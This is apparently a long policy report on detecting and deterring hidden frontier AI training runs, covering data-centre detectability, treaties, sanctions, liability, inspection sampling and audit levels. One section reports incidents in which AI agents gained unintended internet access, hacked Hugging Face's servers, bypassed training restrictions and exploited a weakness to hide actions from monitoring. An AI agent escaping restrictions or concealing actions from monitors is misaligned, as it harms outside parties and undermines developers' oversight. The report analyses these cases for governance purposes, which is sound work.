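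A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of power and must remove the same amount of heat. It might fit in a 2,000-square-metre building, but the cooling equipment it needs would be unusual on a building that small. Smaller clusters look more ordinary. The table also shows how much training compute each cluster could produce in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | What is visible from outside | Training compute in 90 days | Without concealment | With active concealment |
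|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts of power and cooling | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Mostly detectable | Cannot be ruled out |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or hotel | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | Hard to detect | Very hard to detect |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | Nothing distinctive to find | Nothing distinctive to find |

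The figure of 10,000 rests on one small open analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres, which found every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides little evidence about sites between roughly 3,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. It shows that detection is possible at about 10,000 but does not rule out detecting smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may do better than a public project, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

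Active concealment is even less well understood. A state could put the chips inside a large factory whose electricity use and cooling already look normal. It could also withhold evidence, since getting electricity records requires the local utility's cooperation and flying aircraft overhead requires permission. Only satellites can be used to search without the host state's help, and they show only the outside of buildings.

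Ownership records narrow the search for hidden clusters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, though it has identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is very high and excludes chips whose known owner is secretly working with its government.

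Tracking new chips is more promising because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential printing machines. If every new chip went straight into a monitored data centre, a treaty's members would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A government with its own chip factories could divert part of the output, so inspectors would need access to the factories too.

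### What other governments can do instead of fining

Other governments can gather their own evidence. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly let each side monitor the other with its own technical means, such as satellites, and forbade interference. He also suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge the host country has accepted. But he thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres have a noticeable physical footprint. Agencies may also refuse to reveal their sources, as the American official did over DeepSeek's Blackwell chips, making it harder to convince other governments.

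A right to inspect is less useful if governments are reluctant to use it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher points out that no member has ever requested one. Accusing another state damages relations, and finding nothing would embarrass the accuser. Routine or random inspections avoid these problems because they involve no accusation.

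Economic sanctions are the closest substitute for a fine. Suppose sanctions would cost a country $1 trillion over several years, there is a 30% chance that others detect a hidden run, and a 50% chance that they then agree on sanctions. The expected penalty is

0.3 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $150 billion

This is 30 times the $5 billion that a company gained by evading a ban in the earlier example. But a government may accept an enormous economic loss if its leaders believe that a powerful model would give them a lasting military advantage, or that a rival is secretly building one. North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons despite being under UN sanctions since 2006. Libya, by contrast, gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, after years of sanctions and secret negotiations, and two months after the United States and its allies intercepted a shipment of its centrifuge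 parts.

Sanctions are also less credible against a country that can retaliate. In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Observers widely saw this as retaliation for American chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China has since suspended the ban, currently until 27 January 2027, so it can easily restore the restrictions. If this threat halved the chance that others would impose sanctions, the expected penalty in the example would fall to $75 billion.

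The injured party can also retaliate by resuming the training it had agreed to limit. This requires no court or coalition, and it removes the violator's advantage. But it is an unattractive response to a dangerous technology, because two countries would then be doing what the treaty was meant to prevent.

#### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that major powers already deter one another through the threat of sabotage rather than penalties. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and eventually bomb them. A state that expected this response would not have much reason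 to seek dominance through AI.

This proposal has an advantage over fines because a state that sabotages a training run stops it, instead of punishing someone years later, and doesn't need a court's permission. Sabotage also has precedents, such as the Stuxnet computer worm, which is widely attributed to the United States and Israel and is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009–10.

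The threat is weak against hidden runs, though, because a state can't sabotage a data centre it hasn't found. It also gives governments a reason to hide, scatter and fortify their clusters. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Iraq greatly expanded a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered ten years later. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or hastened the effort to build one.

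The threat could also fail because nobody knows which training runs should trigger it. Rivals would have to judge from outside whether a run was about to produce a decisive advantage, which is harder than recognising a nuclear attack. They might act too late, or start a war over an ordinary commercial model. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how serious such an error can be. The American and British governments claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors had found no such weapons before the invasion, and American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in 1991.

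Finally, a state might not dare to carry out the threat against a nuclear power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Both measures would make the threat somewhat more believable, but a government would still need inspections or very good intelligence to tell whether a suspicious building contained a prohibited run.

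### Proposals for a treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would rely first on evidence, with pressure as a backup. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could use its own intelligence to check compliance. The draft provides for export controls, sanctions and visa bans against violators and states that do not join, and for disrupting the development of superintelligence "if needed".

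The limit of 16 chips makes sense arithmetically. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, although they could pass the lower threshold in 18 days. The difficulty is finding larger groups. About 320 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider unhidden data centres mostly detectable only at roughly 30 times that size. The draft's supporters can answer that chips have to be obtained from a supplier, and that its members would combine searches for buildings with supply records, informants and surprise inspections. Even so, the authorities could rule out a cluster of 100,000 chips far more confidently than one of 320.

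A higher limit would be easier to enforce but would permit more capable models. The draft sets a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount. According to the draft, the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about an international deal to restrain AI development, is more optimistic about the threat from large covert projects. In one branch, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's 200 million. The scenario holds that others would very probably detect a project of that size, though it is less confident of this than of its forecast for 2040, when it expects lie detectors and better technical checks to make everyone confident that no such project exists. It also argues that the project would progress slowly with so small a share of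 the world's chips.

This is compatible with *How to Catch a GPU* if the 500,000 chips sit in one place, because Koopmanschap and Barten say the largest hidden site they can't rule out would have 100,000 chips. If the state divided the chips among ten sites of 50,000, each site would fall within the uncertain range, but the state would have ten chances of being found out. If each site had an independent 20% chance of discovery, the chance that others would find at least one would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. That figure is probably too high, because the same government would use the same methods to hide every site, so the chances of discovery would probably not be independent.

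### The talks between the United States and China

No treaty of this kind is under negotiation. The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that later that month they agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The November round was due on the 27th, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it went ahead.

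Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding is weaker than the Biological Weapons Convention in that the convention at least had a text.

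The topics expected for the November US-China talks were narrower than a treaty on training runs. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed a shared definition of serious risks, rules for reporting incidents and a role for other countries. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. An incident channel could help after a hidden run had visibly gone wrong, but it would not reveal a run that either government had kept quiet. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

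The dialogue also depends on trade relations, because it began within the trade talks. The current truce expires on 10 January 2027, and on 25 November Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

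## Can punishment afterwards deter a single catastrophic run?

Even a private developer that courts can easily reach may be hard to deter if a single training run could cause a catastrophe. A government can fine developers for hiding runs. It can also make them liable for the harm their runs cause, which should give them a reason to make the runs safe. But liability is a much weaker deterrent than it seems when the harm is very large.

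### Why a developer may discount a catastrophe

Suppose a run has a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. A developer with $3 billion in assets couldn't pay for all of that harm, so its own expected loss is 0.2% of $3 billion, or $6 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than $6 million on preventing the disaster, although society would gain from spending up to $2 billion.

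The harm may also come before anyone discovers the run. A fine imposed years later can still deter a developer, but only if the developer expects a working court to collect it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that a catastrophe could leave the legal system unable to function.

Some developers may think the gain is worth risking any penalty. Suppose a developer with $3 billion in assets expects a powerful model to earn it $1 trillion. If a court would take everything the developer has, the earlier formula implies that hiding the run is unprofitable only when the chance of detection exceeds 99.7%. Even this figure assumes that the court could recover the $1 trillion.

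Finally, a developer who believes its run is safe expects to pay almost nothing for harm. If it puts the chance of disaster at one in a million instead of 0.2%, it expects to cause $1 million of harm instead of $2 billion. Raising damages barely helps, because the developer multiplies them by a probability it thinks is close to zero. Overconfident developers are also the most likely to go ahead. If ten developers could carry out such a run, and each has an independent 10% chance of badly underestimating the danger, the chance that at least one underestimates it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

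An overconfident developer can still fear punishment for concealment, because the punishment doesn't depend on whether the run causes harm. With a 10% chance of detection, a $600 million fine costs it an expected $60 million, however safe it thinks the run is. It may take the fine more seriously than a developer who expects a disaster, since it expects the courts to survive and collect it. Fines for concealment can therefore push an overconfident developer to declare its run, so that someone less confident can examine it. The fines won't work if the developer also thinks the run would give it a decisive advantage. They also deter less if its employees share its confidence and see no reason to report the run.

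### When prevention works better than liability

Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards, while safety regulation restricts the risky activity beforehand. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four factors that determine which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

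The case for liability is stronger when the developer understands the risk better than the regulator does. A developer that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to choose precautions, whereas a regulator may demand the wrong ones. AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, but this advantage is smaller before a run, when there is no model to test. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to examine harmless runs as well.

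The other two considerations favour prevention when the harm could be catastrophic. The developer couldn't pay for the damage, and if it had hidden the run, victims might never learn whose model had hurt them. Prevention is therefore better when the possible harm far exceeds the developer's assets or is hard to trace, provided that the regulator can recognise dangerous runs at a tolerable cost. Most of the disagreement is about whether it can.

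In a working-paper version of the article, Shavell (1983) concludes that society should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. But Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and liability deters less when injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

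### Weil's case for liability

Weil, a law professor, accepts that no court could collect compensation for a trillion-dollar disaster. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters, so he proposes charging developers for the risk earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages (payments beyond compensation) to reflect the catastrophe that didn't happen.

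In Weil's example, an AI system deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore divides that $2 billion among the participants, awarding each another $20 million.

Weil would combine this with strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. He would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither insure its system nor raise enough money from investors instead couldn't deploy it. This is a good answer to overconfidence because it brings in an insurer that loses money if the developer is wrong. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in February 2026 in which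 Weil was to defend the same combination.

American courts would have to change their practice first. They usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award large multiples of the actual harm, such as the multiple of 200 in Weil's example. Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never occurred. Weil replies that a regulator has to make a similar estimate before seeing how the system fails.

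The proposal depends heavily on a smaller accident happening first, because the developer never pays if the first accident is the catastrophe. Punitive damages of $2 billion make the developer bear the full risk only if a smaller accident is certain. If its chance is 10%, the developer expects to pay $200 million, and the court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference. At a 0.1% chance, the award would have to be $2 trillion. A developer with $3 billion in assets can be made to bear the full risk only if the chance of a smaller accident is at least two-thirds.

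Weil concedes that liability works poorly if warnings are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to think they are. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he agrees that liability could strongly encourage companies to eliminate the warnings without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He proposes basing punitive damages on how closely the smaller harm is connected to the larger risk, so that a developer saves little by fixing only the visible failures.

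Insurance doesn't fully solve the problem either. If an insurer covers at most $10 billion, a 0.2% risk of catastrophe has an expected cost to it of $20 million. That is a hundredth of the expected harm, so the premium will reflect only a small part of the danger. Weil's insurance requirement also takes effect only when a developer deploys a system. A developer that keeps a hidden model to itself may never approach an insurer, even though the model could do harm before deployment.

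### Harm before release

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

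On 26 May, while OpenAI was still training its models, an agent gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended it to have. On 11 July, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI detected the activity through its monitoring on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day, by which time Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the research organisation METR, also describes a hack lasting several days.

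The next incident happened during a training run on 20 September, when an agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under a procedure OpenAI had announced a month earlier, staff were to pause a run immediately if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

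In both incidents, OpenAI failed to contain its models; neither involved an unreported run. But they show that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, even if the developer never plans to release it. In July, a ban on sales or an insurance requirement that began at deployment would have come too late. The damage was limited, though, and the incidents don't show how likely a catastrophe is during training.

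They also give Weil's proposal mixed support. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", and Hugging Face is the kind of identifiable victim that could sue. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, agreed that it was a major warning but thought it might be the last one.

Earlier warnings stayed inside the company. An OpenAI team noticed the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warnings. Nolan (2026) describes another incident that year, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Some employees had known for weeks, but the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it.

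Courts can't award punitive damages for a warning incident that hurts nobody outside the company, or for one whose victims don't know who was responsible. A developer that is hiding a run would have even more reason to keep such incidents secret.

### Training takes months and investigations take years

Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical large run takes two to six months. In the whistleblowing cases that Beri and Baker studied, continuous wrongdoing lasted a median of three years, long enough for a developer to complete six to 18 such runs in a row.

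| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Recommended notice before a run starts | A few days to four weeks |
| A typical large run | Two to six months |
| OpenAI: from unintended internet access to the attack on Hugging Face | 46 days |
| OpenAI: from the attack to the company's own alert | 8 days |
| OpenAI: from acknowledging the September alert to stopping the run | 2.5 hours |
| Continuous wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's cases | Median of three years |
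| Super Micro case: from the alleged start of smuggling to sentencing | Almost four years |

These delays don't matter much if the only aim is to make concealment unprofitable, because a larger fine can offset late payment. But no fine can make up for the damage if a catastrophic run is discovered too late to prevent it.

Erben and colleagues compare six moments at which a developer could notify a regulator. Three to 12 months before training, the developer may know roughly how many chips it will have, but its plans are still very uncertain. After training, it knows exactly how much compute it used, but they call notification at that point "too late for preventive governance". They recommend notification when the developer commits its chips and money to the run, because its estimate is reliable by then and it hasn't yet used most of the compute. They give inconsistent estimates of how much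 warning this would provide, ranging from a few days to four weeks.

The EU's two-week notification deadline could use up that time. If a developer commits resources one week before training and then takes the full two weeks to notify, the Commission learns of the run a week after it starts. More than a tenth of a two-month run would already be over.

### What would have to exist before a run starts

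To prevent a catastrophic run, a regulator needs to know about it in advance, and someone must have the power to stop it. Requiring notice, requiring permission and controlling the chips each provide part of this.

#### Notice

Advance notice gives officials time to ask questions and prepare tests. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers describe their cluster, expected utilisation and schedule, then send more detail after training and again when the model is final. A regulator that needs four weeks to set up an evaluation must receive notice at least four weeks before the model is complete.

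A notice filed before training contains little information about how dangerous the model will be. Some developers may also switch from separate training runs to continuous updates, which would leave no obvious starting date. In that case, Erben and colleagues would require notice when a developer commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set time.

Notice works best if someone keeps monitoring the run after it begins. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI called for changes to California's SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. But a developer's own monitoring can fail. In October, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times'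 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

#### Permission

If a developer needs a licence to train, it can't start until someone else has accepted its reasons for thinking the run is safe. This addresses overconfidence, because the developer's own estimate of the danger no longer decides whether the run goes ahead. It also makes punishment simpler, because prosecutors have to prove only that the developer trained without a licence. They don't have to wait for harm or show what caused it.

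But a licensing office can refuse only developers that apply, and one hiding a run will not apply. A licence requirement therefore depends on a complete list of runs as much as a notification duty does.

#### Control over the chips

Physical limits, such as the earlier proposal to connect chips in small groups with only slow links between them, can stop a developer that neither notifies the regulator nor applies for a licence. A cloud company could also refuse to provide enough chips for the run until it had seen a licence. Neither measure would affect an undeclared cluster that a developer built for itself.

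Inspections can help to prevent harm only if they find a run early. Shavit designed his inspection scheme to find most hidden runs within a month of their end, which is soon enough for a fine but may be too late to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a hidden run uses 1% of the listed chips for 90 days, and inspectors examine 299 randomly chosen chips at an even rate over that period. Their chance of finding the run is 95% by the end, but only

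- after 30 days: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%
- after seven days: 1 − 0.99^23 ≈ 21%

To have a 95% chance of detecting the run within the first week, inspectors would need to examine 299 chips every week, or about 13 times as many over the whole run. They would also need authority to halt the run at once. If the developer could keep training while it contested the order in court, it might finish before the judge ruled.

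### The burden on safe runs

Critics of prior approval object that it delays many safe runs to stop a rare dangerous one. Weil argues that regulators understand the technology less well than developers do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. He blames safety rules for almost entirely stifling nuclear power in the United States, even though engineers knew how to make reactors safe. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that very capable AI is safe, so he doubts that any rules could, short of a ban on models above a certain level of capability.

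Much depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose a review delays each run at a cost of $200 million and would stop half of the runs that would otherwise cause $1 trillion of harm. It is worth the cost if the chance that a given run is catastrophic exceeds

$200 million ÷ (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 0.04%

The review breaks even if one run in 2,500 is catastrophic. At Weil's figure of 0.2%, it would be worth five times its cost, but at one run in 100,000 it would waste a lot of money. Nobody can estimate the probability well enough to know whether the review is worthwhile. A regulator can make it more likely to be worthwhile by working faster, since a review that fits into the notice period delays the developer little.

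A regulator can also review fewer runs. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This would spare most developers from review, but better algorithms may eventually allow someone to train a dangerous model below the new threshold.

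Requiring prior approval also makes concealment more attractive, so the break-even chance of detection in the earlier EU example was 33% for a licensing rule and only 3% for a notification duty. If a government introduces licences without getting better at finding hidden runs, cautious developers will wait for approval, but overconfident ones will have more reason to train in secret.

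## How much assurance does each level of risk justify?

More checking finds more hidden runs, but it costs money, exposes secrets and gives officials more power over developers. A regulator therefore has to decide how sure it needs to be that no runs are hidden. Nuclear inspectors have set explicit targets for this kind of certainty for decades, and AI researchers have recently proposed a scale of their own.

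### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

The IAEA starts by defining a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

The time inspectors have to notice a theft depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1–3 weeks for pure compounds, 1–3 months for used reactor fuel, and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested the factories it needs. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a further assumption that the state has planned every step to avoid discovery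 until it has at least one weapon.

Inspectors then choose a target chance of detection, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%. To reach it, they examine a random sample of

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the number a violator would have to falsify, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. For a hidden run on 4,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000, this gives 6, 18 and 58 chips for the three targets. The actual chance of detection can be lower, because an inspector may examine a falsified item without recognising it.

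An AI regulator could set similar targets, with a compute threshold as the quantity and the time before the model could do harm as the deadline. But the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, while the compute needed for a dangerous model is uncertain and falls as algorithms improve.

Another difference is that used reactor fuel has to go through a reprocessing plant before anyone can make a bomb from it. This helps explain why the IAEA can reduce its checks at some facilities once it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity in a country. But a developer can hide a training run entirely within a declared cluster, so even a regulator who was sure that no secret clusters existed would still have to check the declared ones.

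Nuclear inspectors also have trouble with very large facilities. If a plant handles so much material that measurement errors add up to a significant quantity, someone could remove that much without the accounts looking wrong. Large AI clusters cause the same problem, since a training run at the EU threshold can use less computation than the error in an outsider's estimate of how much computation the cluster did.

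Some of the IAEA's methods would transfer well to data centres. At certain fuel factories, operators submit production data in near real time, and inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice to check it against what is there. A developer that had to log its jobs every day would likewise have to commit to an account of them before it knew when inspectors were coming. The IAEA can also inspect several sites at once, so that operators cannot move material between them to cover a shortage. Simultaneous visits to data centres would stop a developer from moving the same chips between them to make up the declared number.

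### Four levels of AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of companies that build the most capable models. An assurance level grades a check by how much confidence it gives and what deception it could withstand. The readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026, and the last two assume that significant investment would begin soon after.

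| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | Forecast readiness | Rough cost | Would it find undisclosed runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, through its normal interface, plus some internal information | Already possible | $300,000–600,000 | No |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, compute records and staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more | No |
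| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, detailed compute accounts, and any process or decision | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year | Major ones, if compute accounting is good enough |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all infrastructure, hardware samples and facilities, at short notice | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year | Yes, even relatively small ones |

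At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they gather more evidence themselves and can catch careless work, but they still assume the company isn't deceiving them about what they haven't seen. Only the two highest levels test whether the company has disclosed everything. An AAL-3 auditor might conclude that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed threshold, though Brundage and colleagues say a very sceptical party would not rely on this when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 adds several independent audit teams, unannounced inspections, rewards for employees who reveal unaccounted-for computing, and attempts to defeat the checks.

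The paper recommends AAL-1 for developers of frontier models in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. This is realistic, since the paper calls AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. But auditors could miss a hidden run even at a company that followed this advice, so a government should not treat a good AAL-2 report as evidence that the company has declared everything.

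Unlike the IAEA's targets, the four levels have no probabilities attached. To use AAL-3 in the formula for deterrence, a regulator would first have to estimate what share of hidden runs such an audit would catch. Audits also cover only companies that auditors know about, so even AAL-4 would not find a run by an unknown developer. The cost estimates are very uncertain, as Brundage and colleagues stress, and the AAL-4 estimate would be far too low if that level required companies to replace insecure chips.

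### What better checks are worth

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a particular developer hides a run, and better checks would raise the chance of catching it before it does harm from 50% to 90%. The yearly chance of a run that nobody catches in time falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. The checks are then worth up to 0.4% of the average harm such a run would cause:

- an unreported ordinary model, with an average harm of $50 million: $200,000 a year
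- a run with a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm: $8 million a year
- a prohibited run with a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm: $400 million a year

On these invented figures, the first case would not justify even the cheapest audit, the second would justify spending several million dollars a year, and the third would justify a lot of new hardware. If the chance of a hidden run were ten times higher or lower, all three values would change by the same factor, so the prohibited run would still justify 2,000 times as much spending as the ordinary one. The calculation leaves out deterrence, so better checks are worth more than it shows if they also discourage developers from hiding runs.

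### Trading checks against fines

A regulator can keep concealment unprofitable with fewer checks if fines are higher. In the earlier licensing example, a developer gains $200 million by hiding a run and faces a fine of $600 million, so the chance of detection must reach one third. Informants, leaks and outside researchers might supply 10%. If random checks catch a share *c* of the runs that those routes miss, the total chance of detection is

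1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − c)

For this to reach one third, *c* must be about 26%. The table repeats the calculation for other fines. Its last column applies if the hidden run uses 1% of the listed chips and inspecting any chip it uses would prove the violation.

| Fine | Total chance of detection needed | Share of the remaining runs that checks must catch | Chip inspections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 80% | 78% | 150 |
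| $400 million | 50% | 44% | 59 |
| $600 million | 33% | 26% | 30 |
| $1 billion | 20% | 11% | 12 |
| $2 billion | 10% | 0% | 0 |

A regulator could also reach a 26% chance of detection by auditing randomly selected developers. If each audit had a 90% chance of finding a hidden run, the regulator would have to audit 29% of developers during the period in which a run could be found. If each audit had a 50% chance, it would have to audit 52%. If each had only a 20% chance, auditing every developer would not be enough.

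Besides raising the chance of detection, frequent inspections make the developer pay sooner, an advantage the table leaves out. If the developer paid the $600 million three years late and discounted future money at 20% a year, checks would have to catch 53% of the remaining runs instead of 26%.

The trade-off ends when the gain exceeds the fine. In the earlier ban example, a developer that gains $5 billion and pays a $600 million fine comes out ahead even if inspectors catch it every time.

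Checks can still work beyond that point if they stop the run before the developer benefits from it. A developer that inspectors catch then pays the fine and gains nothing, so hiding is unprofitable if the chance of being stopped exceeds

$5 billion ÷ ($5 billion + $0.6 billion) ≈ 89%

That is close to the IAEA's highest common target. It is also much harder to meet than one third, because inspectors must find the run while it is under way and have the authority to halt it. For a state laboratory that ignores fines, stopping the run may be all that checks can achieve.

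### How intrusive should the checks be?

Erben and colleagues would keep satellite surveillance and similar monitoring as a last resort. As external authors, they speak for themselves and not for the Joint Research Centre or the Commission, and they say they are describing options rather than recommending a particular system. Their caution suits the EU's notification duty, since a missed notification seldom does irreversible harm. However, under this approach a regulator may never suspect a developer that keeps its hidden model in-house.

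*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, recommends "trust but verify". Developers would publish more about their safety practices, while outside assessors, protected whistleblowers and incident reports would help show whether their claims were true. This should expose many false claims about known models, but it is less useful for finding unknown models unless a whistleblower comes forward.

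Supporters of treaty-grade verification want evidence that would convince a rival government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that reports by developers don't replace outside checks. It describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large run, and cloud companies would confirm the notification before providing the chips. Rivals could also jointly build and guard data centres. The case for such measures is strongest when each side would break an agreement if it suspected the other of cheating, because verification lets complying states prove their compliance as well as catching violators.

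But nobody knows whether checks built into chips can achieve this. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic experts think such checks would cost tens of millions of dollars and take two years to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic think they are impossible. A government that signed a ban assuming the optimists were right could be bound by it with no way to verify compliance.

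Privacy is a serious objection to the higher assurance levels. AAL-3 auditors could interview any relevant employee and would have continuous access to internal messages about safety and security, some of which would contain trade secrets or personal information. The UN board says that even the location and capacity of a data centre might reveal something about a country's military plans. Secure facilities and strict limits on what auditors may take away would reduce the danger, but would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the auditors did their work properly.

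Critics can also object to the power that verification gives the state. If cloud companies must confirm government approval before renting out enough chips to train a large model, officials can decide who may train one. They might favour companies with political connections or delay a critic's application. Private auditors would reduce this risk, but they have a different conflict of interest if the company they audit chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay at AAL-3. They expect AAL-4 to need government involvement, so the objection about state power is strongest at the level that gives the best evidence of completeness.

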